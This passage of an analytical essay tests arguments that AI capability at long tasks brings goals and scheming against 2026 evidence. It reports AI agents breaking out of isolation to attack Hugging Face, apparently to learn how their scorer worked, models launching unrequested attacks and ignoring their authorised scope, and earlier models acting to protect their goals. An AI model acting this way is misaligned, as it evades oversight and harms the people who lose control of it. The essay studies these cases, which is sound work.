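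Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why this discovery needed more than an ordinary program. Standard software for searching DNA databases sorts its results by features people chose beforehand, so it misses anything strange in a way nobody expected. A human expert can notice such things but can't read billions of sequences. The ordinary program is like a plan written in advance, and it fails for the reason Soares gave. The agents succeeded because they could react to what they saw.

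Picking one enzyme out of 200,000 takes about 18 bits of selection, roughly midway between the commenter's 7 and 33. But the agents were choosing among stretches of DNA, and a tendency to gather resources wouldn't make an enzyme look more interesting. A bad choice would waste a few weeks of laboratory work. Wentworth's argument applies when a system chooses among courses of action in the world, and here people made almost all of those choices.

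According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's researchers wrote the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. So people chose the type of enzyme. The search took less than a day in a project that ran from spring to September, though the team spent some of that time building its laboratory. Even if the agents saved an expert months of reading, the project was nowhere near the 97 percent that Barnett and Gillen have in mind.

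It is also unclear how much Claude discovered. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic said Claude seemed to be the first to recognise that the repeats and a partner protein belong to a larger system. Nobody knows what the system does. Yoon and colleagues report that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA during infection, which suggests these pieces might direct the enzyme. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

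### The Copenhagen group

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Irish Times, reported that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the group's work. According to The Insider's Russian account, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude tracked down by itself.

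Mestre had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used the drafts to train later models. The company replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Mestre is moving his work to other AI models.

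Both accounts could be true. Mestre's group hadn't published, so the agent could have searched the literature, found nothing and still been second. Yoon and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude finding the system by reading its DNA, and they traced this to internal signals in the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude could see the pattern without help, but a model that had learned about the enzymes in training might also have known where to look, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic trained on. If Claude depended on Mestre's drafts, the run would be much weaker evidence that AI can do new science, though it would still show agents following leads for 21 hours with little direction.

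Either way, people did the experiment behind the 2022 data, and Claude's contribution was to notice something in sequences and measurements that people had collected. In a footnote, Barnett and Gillen say that the safe and useful AIs they expect to come first won't be able to speed up research dramatically, because they will lack skills such as seeing patterns in data and drawing the right conclusions, designing novel experiments, working out theories from data and inventing new ways to think about a problem. Claude has now shown at least some of the first of these skills. There is less evidence for the others, although in January Anthropic described Biomni, a Stanford system in which a Claude-powered agent can form hypotheses and design laboratory protocols in more than 25 areas of biology.

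### From a protein to a drug

Anthropic's work on proteins is closer to medicine. A binder is a molecule that sticks to a chosen protein, and many drugs work by binding. In August the company reported that Claude had tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic reported the results itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Some of the targets came from earlier design contests. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, Claude had access to the entries in four of the six contests but was told not to use existing binders as a starting point.

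Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that results have come faster in mathematics because they are quick to check, while results in the life sciences take longer and cost more to test. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that science needs experiments. Adaptyv Bio, which tested designs for Anthropic, thinks the next step is to connect a general model and specialised design tools to an automated laboratory, so that the AI can learn from its own results. Amodei hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment with safeguards.

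Anthropic acknowledged that a binder is only the first step toward a drug. Someone still has to make it safe in the body, test it in animals and then in people, raise money, recruit patients and satisfy regulators. A plan could succeed at these later stages by mistreating patients or misleading officials, so this is where Wentworth's ranked list would start to matter. Enterprise DNA (2026), a commercial blog, says that no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US regulator as of August. R&D World reported that Anthropic planned its own drug programme for neglected diseases, but that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of its life sciences leaders, didn't say what would happen to promising candidates when they were ready for clinical trials.

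## The claim that long tasks bring wanting with them

In 2023, no AI could stay on course through a task like developing a drug, which takes years and involves setbacks at nearly every stage. No AI seemed to want much either. Nate Soares thought these two facts were nearly the same. If he was right, AI should start to act as though it wants things as it gets better at long tasks. AI got much better at them over the next three years, so we can begin to check his prediction.

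### Two sides of one coin

Soares published *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023. He was answering people who pointed out that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He labelled the post vague and called its point almost tautological. AI was bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large new engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and it showed little behaviour that looked like desire. Soares called these "two sides of the same coin". He said it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AI began to succeed at such tasks without acting more as though it wanted things.

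He meant "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which depends only on how reliably a system reaches an outcome. People don't think an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably describe it by its goal, without any theory of how it works inside.

Soares argues that plans for long tasks keep failing because the world is large and nobody can fully observe it. A system that drifts to a new target after each setback won't reach its original one. A system that does reach distant targets must therefore be good at noticing what went wrong, finding a way around it and returning to the same target. Soares calls this returning "wanting".

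Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding this gets. If a task brings $n$ independent obstacles and a system gets past each with probability $r$, it finishes half the time when

$$r^{n} = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 2^{-1/n}$$

Suppose an obstacle comes up every ten minutes. A one-hour task then has 6 obstacles, and to have an even chance of finishing, the system must get past each with a probability of 89 percent. A 16-hour task has 96, and the required probability is 99.3 percent. Longer tasks therefore need much better recovery from setbacks, and this part of the argument is the hardest to dispute. But this calculation doesn't show that the goal must come from the system itself, because a person or a program around the model could restate it after every setback.

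Soares's second claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument, was that a system may not pursue the target its developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control. He thought a trained system's real target would very probably be a mix of things that had correlated with success in training. Developers who want help with long projects could then end up with a machine that is good at overcoming obstacles in general but pursues a slightly wrong target, and their attempts to switch it off would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

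The two claims are separate because a very persistent system could still be pursuing exactly what its user requested. A later reviewer of the post thought the first claim correct but obvious. People worried about AI risk are glad that language models don't pursue distant goals on their own, while investors who want an AI that can found and run a company see this as a defect to fix. The reviewer also listed three ways to avoid the problem that Soares had not discussed. The system might also want to act with integrity, and put that above its other goals when they conflict. Its developers might make it persistent in a way that never makes turning against them look attractive. Or people might decide not to build such systems and keep a human in the loop.

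The flipped chessboard example showed that a system can get past every obstacle inside a game and ignore those outside it. Soares's argument therefore works only if the obstacles come from the open world.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who had bet against Yudkowsky on olympiad gold, objected that Soares was using "wanting" in two senses. A system that is good at telling you which action would get the most of X will also propose good strategies for Y if you ask about Y instead, and in both cases it will suggest ways around obstacles. By Soares's definition, the system wants whatever you ask about, so you control what it wants. Christiano said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, or to test for it. He thought Soares's post was persuasive because it shifted from a harmless sense, in which any system that finishes a long task wants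 to finish it by definition, to an alarming one, in which the system will undermine tests and safety measures.

He also questioned the premise, because in 2023 language models connected to tools could already turn back toward a target after a setback. If that counts as wanting, it is unclear why Soares said these models hardly wanted anything.

One defender of Soares replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that a model with a suitable prompt and a scaffold like AutoGPT already wanted things to some degree. The defender added that the title mentions only wanting, not hidden or uncontrollable wanting. On this reading, people should first agree that ability at long tasks brings wanting, and then argue about whether they will be able to see and change what the systems want. A critic answered that it would be clearer to say that developers are building increasingly competent agents, which would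 be frightening if their aims ever conflicted with ours. The defender agreed, saying they already made almost exactly this case to people.

Another reply was that Soares would agree that a system can achieve X without wanting X, and that he was asking whether it can achieve something very hard without wanting anything. Someone can work out a plan to destroy the world because they were asked to, but they are then pursuing another goal, such as answering the question. The commenter suggested that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. That last step is a guess about training, and the argument from obstacles doesn't support it.

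Other commenters asked which part of the system has the goal. The language model alone may pursue whatever the latest prompt asks for and have no preferences of its own about the world. But if a scaffold keeps asking it for the next step toward one goal, the model and scaffold together may pursue that goal for months. This distinction settles much of the dispute, because Soares's argument applies to the whole system and Christiano's to the model inside it. People can still choose the goal by writing the scaffold, as long as the model has no goals of its own.

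Training might produce an AI that does long tasks without wanting their outcomes. One critic imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's actions and rates how well they seem to serve the project. The AI would learn to take actions that look good to the reviewer, which is different from wanting the outcome six months away. The critic conceded that such an AI might perform much worse than one trained on results. In a separate exchange, a critic said that the agents of 2023 were reassuring because people had designed their scaffolds and could read their intermediate goals in plain text, but conceded that this would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' ability came from it. Developers have since done a lot of it, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed how much a model can gain from it. Christiano's objection is therefore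 weaker for today's agents than it was for those of 2023.

Someone else pointed out that people have many aims they don't try to preserve. An apple pie business may open when pies are profitable and close when they aren't, without anyone fighting to keep making pies. Someone replied that the owner's deeper goals, such as money and status, do last. Both points seem right, and they suggest looking for whatever stays constant in an AI while its tasks change.

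Christiano also asked Soares to name a task that AI wouldn't be able to do before it wanted things. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing similar posts after AI had made research ten times faster. A commenter suggested that Soares might answer with a test he had described earlier, in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 is asked what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with indirect answers, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they thought about it longer. This test measures originality and doesn't set a task length at which wanting should appear. Soares's claim therefore gives a direction but no threshold or date to score.

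Christiano expected more capable AI to be more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he thought long tasks had little to do with it. In his view, a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it. He added that every new language model gives us evidence about this.

### The forecast about novels

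Another commenter saw no reason to accept Soares's reasoning and made a prediction against it. They gave a 70 percent chance that by 1 December 2025, AIs would be able to write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with people at least 70 percent of the time on similar tasks. The commenter also gave an 85 percent chance that, if this happened, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together these imply about a 60 percent chance that a tool-like AI could write such novels by then.

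The first half is clear enough to judge, but the second isn't, and the commenter admitted not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Someone replied that defining it was almost the whole disagreement and might take several scientific advances. The commenter thought a bet needed less than that, because the bettors could leave unclear cases unresolved or poll researchers on how much each system seemed to want things. A third person proposed defining a tool by two conditions: it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its instructions, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator meets both conditions, even when it is part of a larger machine that doesn't.

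No published trial appears to have met the forecaster's terms by the deadline, so the prediction was never properly resolved. Most comparisons used much shorter texts. One gave graduates of leading writing programmes and three chatbots from 2024 the same task of writing an excerpt. In *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blogger concluded that AI could apparently outdo professionals at flash fiction (very short stories), at least for undemanding readers, mostly because the professionals' stories were bad. The blogger also thought flash fiction takes very different skills from novels.

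*AutoFiction*, a project described in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer. The researchers built a scaffold for writing and evaluating whole books. Their platform hosts 41 AI-generated books and collects reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and reading times. The researchers say that tests on short pieces give little evidence about whether models can write at book length. Readers found interesting ideas and descriptions in the early books, but also frequent faults. The project didn't blindly compare these books with ones in a bookstore, so it can't settle the 70 percent forecast.

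The project fits another of the forecaster's expectations, that most agency would come from software prompting a model to plan, write, criticise and revise. But a novel is an odd test of an argument about obstacles, because a writer can decide on the ending and go back to plant the clues, and nothing in the world will interfere. A good AI novel would show that length alone doesn't require wanting. Soares chose the example himself, though, so such a novel would still count against what he wrote.

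The forecaster also predicted that by December 2025 somebody would offer a new defence of MIRI's views and that various people still wouldn't have updated their own views. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that year, but the forecast deserves little credit because both things happen in most years.

### How far task length has grown

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, publishes the best-known measure of task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve of the form

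$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $h$ is 16 hours. The model then completes 94 percent of one-hour tasks but only 9 percent of tasks that take a person 160 hours.

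*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. The horizon therefore doubled at least eight times in about three years, or once every four to five months. METR's January table gave a shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while several later estimates by others were about four months.

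The recent figures are less reliable than the early ones. In March METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. It calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that it described as not robust. As of early October it appeared to have published no time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, so it was not known how much further the trend had gone.

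None of this changes the direction of the trend, which is what Soares's argument depends on. The tasks fit his argument less well, because they come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and they mostly lack the suppliers, officials and rivals that interfere with a real project. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do two days' work in any job. METR's horizon also measures only success, so evidence about wanting has to come from elsewhere.

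### The Hugging Face break-in

In the largest case, between 11 and 13 July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later OpenAI found that a group of its own agents had probably done it, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

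METR investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

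This looks a lot like what Soares described. Large numbers of agents got around an obstacle, the isolation, and then went well outside the test without a person urging them on. In August, by contrast, Claude had stopped work on the Riemann hypothesis until a staff member told it to try again.

The motive fits Christiano's forecast better. Agents that want to know how they will be graded are interested in something that was correlated with reward in almost every situation they trained on. The motive doesn't depend on the task being long. It also fits Soares's second claim, that a system's target may only partly overlap with the one its developers intended. But METR inferred the motive from what agents wrote and did, so we should treat it as a good guess. Roughly 500 agents in the same test didn't take part, and it would be useful to know why.

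One incident can't show that such behaviour became more common as horizons grew, but repeated tests provide some evidence. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs in a full simulation, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

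That is nearly a fivefold rise between two models from the same company, but the figures don't separate willingness from skill. They would be about the same if both models attempted the attack in 30 percent of runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while Astra almost always succeeded. Soares could reply that his definition counts reliably reaching an outcome as wanting it, so a model that gets better at finishing what it starts wants the outcome more. That is fair, but Christiano's complaint then applies again, because the definition treats an improvement in competence as a change in what the system wants.

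### Unwanted means and lasting goals

Suppose two hypothetical agents are told to make a program pass its tests, and both edit the tests so that it passes. When the user then asks for a translation, the first agent translates the document and stops. The second looks for a way to copy itself onto another computer while translating, and does the same when asked for a recipe. Both want something in Soares's sense. The first pursued its assigned task by means its user didn't want, but a new prompt redirects it, whereas the second has a goal that persists across tasks.

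The language models that altered their chess games against Stockfish resemble the first agent, as far as anyone can tell. The simulated attacks are harder to classify, since the published rates don't show whether Astra was trying to finish its assignment. The Hugging Face agents probably fall in between. They were all in the same test, so the incident can't show how they would have handled another task. But an interest in scorers could easily recur, because a scorer was present throughout their training. If it does, a new prompt would change the agent's task without changing its interest in how the work will be graded.

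Prompts also seem to control what a system works on better than they control which limits it respects. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after...*, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This somewhat weakens Christiano's reassurance, because a system that works on what you ask for but ignores some of your restrictions can do serious damage even without a lasting goal.

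The clearest signs of a goal that carries over from one situation to another come from models that came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon. In experiments in 2024, these earlier Claude models planned past the end of an episode to protect a goal they already had, and the tasks were short conversations. Their goal therefore didn't depend on being able to finish long projects, which again suggests that horizon isn't the main variable.

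Long runs that stayed on task support the same conclusion. The Navier–Stokes run used about eight times as many agents as the July test, and the enzyme search used nearly as many. The published accounts describe no agent in either run pursuing anything outside its assignment. These agents persisted through failed ideas and dead ends, so by Soares's definition they wanted their proofs and enzymes. OpenAI isolated the mathematics agents, but the plan for the July test also included isolation.

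What the agents were working on may explain more of the difference than how long they worked. A hacking test rewards an agent for getting past barriers, and the barrier around the test is another one. Getting past a barrier doesn't help an agent prove a theorem unless it needs something on the other side, such as more computers. Getting past barriers could also help an agent on a drug project, where suppliers and regulators stand in the way of the result. If so, we should expect trouble on long projects in business or medicine sooner than on equally long ones in mathematics.

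Soares's first claim has held up in the weak sense he gave it. Systems that finish longer tasks recover from more setbacks, though this was close to true by definition. The July break-in gives his second claim limited support, since the agents seem to have pursued something other than what OpenAI asked for. Nobody has tested his final step on the kind of system he described, one that would treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle to its own project.

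Researchers could test Soares's view against Christiano's by giving the same long assignments to models with similar time horizons but very different amounts of reinforcement learning on scored tasks. Soares's argument implies about the same amount of unrequested steering from each model, while Christiano's implies more from the models with more scored training, especially steering aimed at the scorer. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

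## Did language models refute the classical view?

Critics began citing language models against the classical view in 2022, when the models could write essays but could complete few tasks on their own. The critics argue that if great ability brings goals and a drive for power, some sign of these should have appeared as the models improved. Four of the main critiques describe the failed prediction differently, and some descriptions match what the classical writers wrote better than others.

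### What the critics say the view predicted

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman ask what would have to be true for people to lose control to an AI. They say a system has a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification as short-term goals, and call a goal long-term only if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world.

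Barak and Edelman concluded that the fear of losing control depends on two hypotheses. The first, which they accepted for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If the second is false, people could defend themselves with short-term AIs that are just as good. This hypothesis is close to the necessity version of the claim, and they thought it was probably false.

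Part of their case is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models beat rules of thumb for forecasts a few days ahead but hardly at all for distant dates, and they expect much the same in business and politics. They cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large companies were about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about machines, because human scores cover a narrow range and a company can't run many copies of its chief executive, as it could with an AI.

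The rest of the argument concerns training. Suppose a system gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $q$ of leading to a dead end. Then only a fraction $(1-q)^H$ of its attempts earn any reward to learn from. If $q$ is 1 percent (an invented figure), about 37 percent of attempts earn a reward at 100 steps and about 0.004 percent at 1,000. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short objectives, and they saw no reason why such training would reliably produce long-term goals.

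Barak and Edelman gave the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests, and that also writes the tests for its own future work. They saw no reason to worry that it would write a faulty test now, accept a low score, and collect high scores later, because training scores each task separately and never rewards the sacrifice. As evidence, they noted that GPT-3 doesn't steer its text into endless repetitions of "blah". After ten or so repetitions, the next "blah" is very easy to predict, so a model that maximized its total score over a long text would accept a few bad guesses and then repeat the word forever.

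That reasoning has held up fairly well. Models have cheated on their current task, as some did when playing chess against Stockfish, but short-term training can reward such cheating. The 2024 experiments in which Claude models planned past the end of an episode fit it less well. The essay says that short-term systems cannot have long-term goals "by design", though it acknowledges in a footnote that training in short episodes might produce them by accident.

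Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, also AI researchers, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 percent in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they regard it as a tail risk, worth considering but not the world's main danger. They have argued most directly against the prediction that ordinary training will probably produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later.

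Joe Carlsmith had given one argument for this in a report on scheming. A system that honestly does what its trainers reward needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any final goal, since behaving well for now helps with all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should be expected to find one, other things equal. The argument adds a count of possible goals to instrumental convergence, and it supports the default version of the claim.

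Belrose and Pope answered, in a draft quoted by Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. Some arithmetic of my own shows how badly it fails. Take sums of two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are $10^8$ possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. Suppose the training set covers a tiny share of the questions, and we pick at random a function that gets all of those right. There are about $2^{10^8}$ ways to choose which half of the other questions it gets right, and it gets each one right by luck once in 19,999 times, so its chance of scoring at least half is roughly

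$$2^{10^8}\left(\tfrac{1}{19{,}999}\right)^{10^8/2} \approx 10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$$

Real networks trained on such sums do answer new ones correctly, so counting functions is almost useless for predicting which function training will find. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that his own counting arguments had always been about settings of a network's weights, or a formal preference for simple programs, rather than functions. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count in it. He also accepted that refuting a bad argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is impossible.

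Turner proved the theorems about power-seeking policies and now thinks the thousands of hours he spent on them were misdirected. He takes the failed prediction to be that networks will eventually become schemers as developers enlarge them, even if training consists only of pretraining and some light reinforcement learning from human ratings. He also quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which says that reinforcement learning looks unpromising because it typically creates a system that tries to maximise a reward signal. Turner objects that reward is a number controlling how strongly each training step changes the network, and that the network needn't try to maximise it. Reinforcement learning from human ratings later became one of the best tools for making models behave.

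This is the critics' clearest example of a dated classical forecast that went wrong. Turner added in 2024 that nobody had ever trained a system that intentionally maximised its reward. That claim became harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test's scorer worked. Wanting to understand a scorer is closer to maximising reward than anything Turner had to explain, though it isn't the same thing.

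Turner's post explicitly excludes systems trained to be agents. When a reader asked about training a general model for a very long time on rich tasks and scoring it by outcomes, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, saying "you train for agency, you might well get agency". His refutation therefore applies much better to the chat models of 2024 than to the agents of 2026.

The latest of the four critics is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, mostly warns about AI, but it also contains a short argument against the classical view. He describes that view as the claim that if developers train a model to reach many different goals, it will learn to seek power, because power helps with most of them, and will go on doing so in the real world.

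He thinks this rests on a hidden assumption that a model must have one narrow, coherent goal and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn to predict, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from its goal.

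Amodei's description fits Omohundro, who expected a machine to settle on a single utility function. It fits Bostrom less well, because he allowed for agents with incoherent beliefs, and it hardly fits Barnett and Gillen, because they allowed for constraints. Amodei also attributes to the pessimists the claim that training will "inevitably" lead to power-seeking, which is stronger than what any of these writers said. His own more moderate view is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. For example, a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. He grants that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks, which is most of what the horizon version claims.

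### Understanding values and pursuing goals

People often mix up this dispute with one about human values. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had called this scene a fairly realistic picture of AI in a 2017 talk. GPT-4 usually did what people meant. It could also judge which outcomes were good or bad about as well as an average person, and developers could in principle use those judgments to define an AI's objective. Barnett concluded that specifying what people want was easier than MIRI had suggested, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about what people want.

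Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of, and that the hard part was making it care. He meant that complicated values are a small target when shaping what an AI prefers. Another defender compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger, which also takes very little code and leaves the difficult part unsolved. A critic answered that a stranger would be slower and less informed than the AI asking, whereas a language model can be part of the AI itself.

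Whether a system understands values and whether it pursues goals are separate questions. A chess engine pursues checkmate without knowing anything about values. Bostrom's hypothetical happiness machine understands people perfectly and still puts electrodes in their brains, and a chat model can discuss ethics sensibly without pursuing any goal. So even if GPT-4 refuted MIRI's view on values, that wouldn't tell us whether systems that can do harder tasks will pursue goals. The two disputes get confused because the same people argue in both, and because the fact that GPT-4 politely did what people asked seems to count as evidence in both. A helpful answer shows that the model understood the request, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it had a month and a budget for a task and met an obstacle.

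Yudkowsky and Barnett both have a point about the history. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda said it was not sufficient for a system to be smart enough to work out the intended goals, which supports Yudkowsky. But Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task", which supports Barnett.

### Four replies and the dates

Defenders of the classical view have given four replies to the criticism about agency, and we can compare each with texts written before the evidence was available.

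Yudkowsky's answer on values was that he never made the prediction. He can say the same about agency, with more support from his record. He told Karnofsky in 2012 that a smarter-than-human oracle was unlikely but not impossible, and told Ngo in 2021 that a superhuman theorem prover without agency was plausible. This answer doesn't defend everyone in the tradition. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, and Karnofsky was arguing against people who told him that AGI had to be an agent.

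Another defense of the classical view is that its argument concerned stronger systems. Ruthenis, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that if language models are safe, that shows only that they fall outside the class of humanlike minds the argument was about. The defense predates ChatGPT, since Bostrom made a similar point in 2014 when he wrote that these problems matter little for systems that people can still control. Omohundro's texts support it less, because his argument required only modest foresight, which today's models already have.

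Byrnes gives a version of the reply that the argument concerned systems trained differently. He points out that people can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it and without their brains erasing it, so an argument that training removes hidden aims can't hold for every system that learns. Belrose denied that their case depended on AI resembling a language model, and thought it worked wherever developers can adjust a network's insides directly. In a remark that Barnett quotes, Soares conceded that language models would not be subject to an argument that humanity would be foreign to a simple "seed AI", a program that had grown by improving itself with little exposure to people. He didn't recall anybody having made that argument.

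The texts written at the time give mixed support to the reply that the danger lay in training agents, not in scaling alone. Omohundro began with a machine that rewrites itself, and before ChatGPT existed, Ngo and colleagues had tied goals of wide scope to training on long tasks. But Yudkowsky's 2021 warning covered sufficiently superhuman versions of the obvious successors to then-current methods. In a footnote written "to stave off revisionism", Turner insists that people really did worry about scaling alone and had not "always known" that the danger lay in training agents. He seems right about that. Anyone who makes this reply also has to accept the results of agent training as a fair test, since developers now do a lot of it.

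The last reply is that language models have goals once someone prompts and scaffolds them. In the discussion under Barnett's post, a commenter called Max H attributed the agency to running the model repeatedly and to the software around it, as in AutoGPT, and thought that such systems might be getting close to having preferences. Gwern's 2016 essay and Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks about an outer framework and longer loops made similar points earlier. Turner agrees with much of this reply, because he also worries about people scaffolding AIs into agents and giving them large projects. The reply is well supported, but it concedes a lot, because people can change a goal they typed into a scaffold, as Christiano objected to Soares.

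### How both sides can feel confirmed

A result counts against a view in proportion to how much less likely the view made it than a rival did. In symbols, with $C$ for the classical view, $R$ for its rival and $E$ for the result,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Let $E$ be the event that, once AI can prove theorems that the best mathematicians cannot, it does so in bounded runs that end with a proof and cause no harm. Without the condition that AI has this ability, people would also lose credit for misjudging how soon AI would become good at mathematics. The probabilities below are illustrative.

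Suppose $E$ had a probability of 80 percent under the rival view. If its probability under the classical view was 5 percent, success is evidence against the classical view at $80/5 = 16$ to 1, and someone who started at even odds should now give that view about 6 percent. If its probability under the classical view was 50 percent, the ratio is only $80/50 = 1.6$ to 1, and the same person should give the view 38 percent. Ngo's 2021 forecast and Barak and Edelman's essay support a high probability under the rival view. The probability under the classical view depends on which version of that view is used.

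| Version of the claim | What the dated texts support | Illustrative probability of $E$ | Odds against the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Barnett and Gillen (2024) classed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a hard task needing goal-directedness | 5% | 16 to 1 |
| Default, for narrow provers | Yudkowsky (2021) thought a non-agentic formal prover plausible | 50% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Default, for general models | Yudkowsky's exception covered a shallow prover with a separate search | 20% | 4 to 1 |
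| Horizon | Ngo and colleagues (2022) and Soares (2023) linked goals to long, open tasks | 70 to 80% | about 1 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 against the necessity version is fair, although even Barnett and Gillen didn't go as far as its claim that every such solver would be dangerous. The 1.6 to 1 ratio against Yudkowsky's version is fair if we consider only machines like AlphaProof. But most of the 2026 results came from general models, so I'd put the ratio against his version nearer 4 to 1. That is substantial, but it would still leave someone who was 90 percent confident at about 69 percent.

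Readers also see more than one result. Suppose a believer starts with 70 percent on the classical view and a sceptic with 30, and both consider the mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in. The believer thinks the view gave the mathematics 50 percent and something like the break-in 60, while the rival gave them 80 and 15. The sceptic agrees about the 60 and the 80, but thinks the view gave the mathematics only 5 percent and that the rival gave the break-in 40. Then

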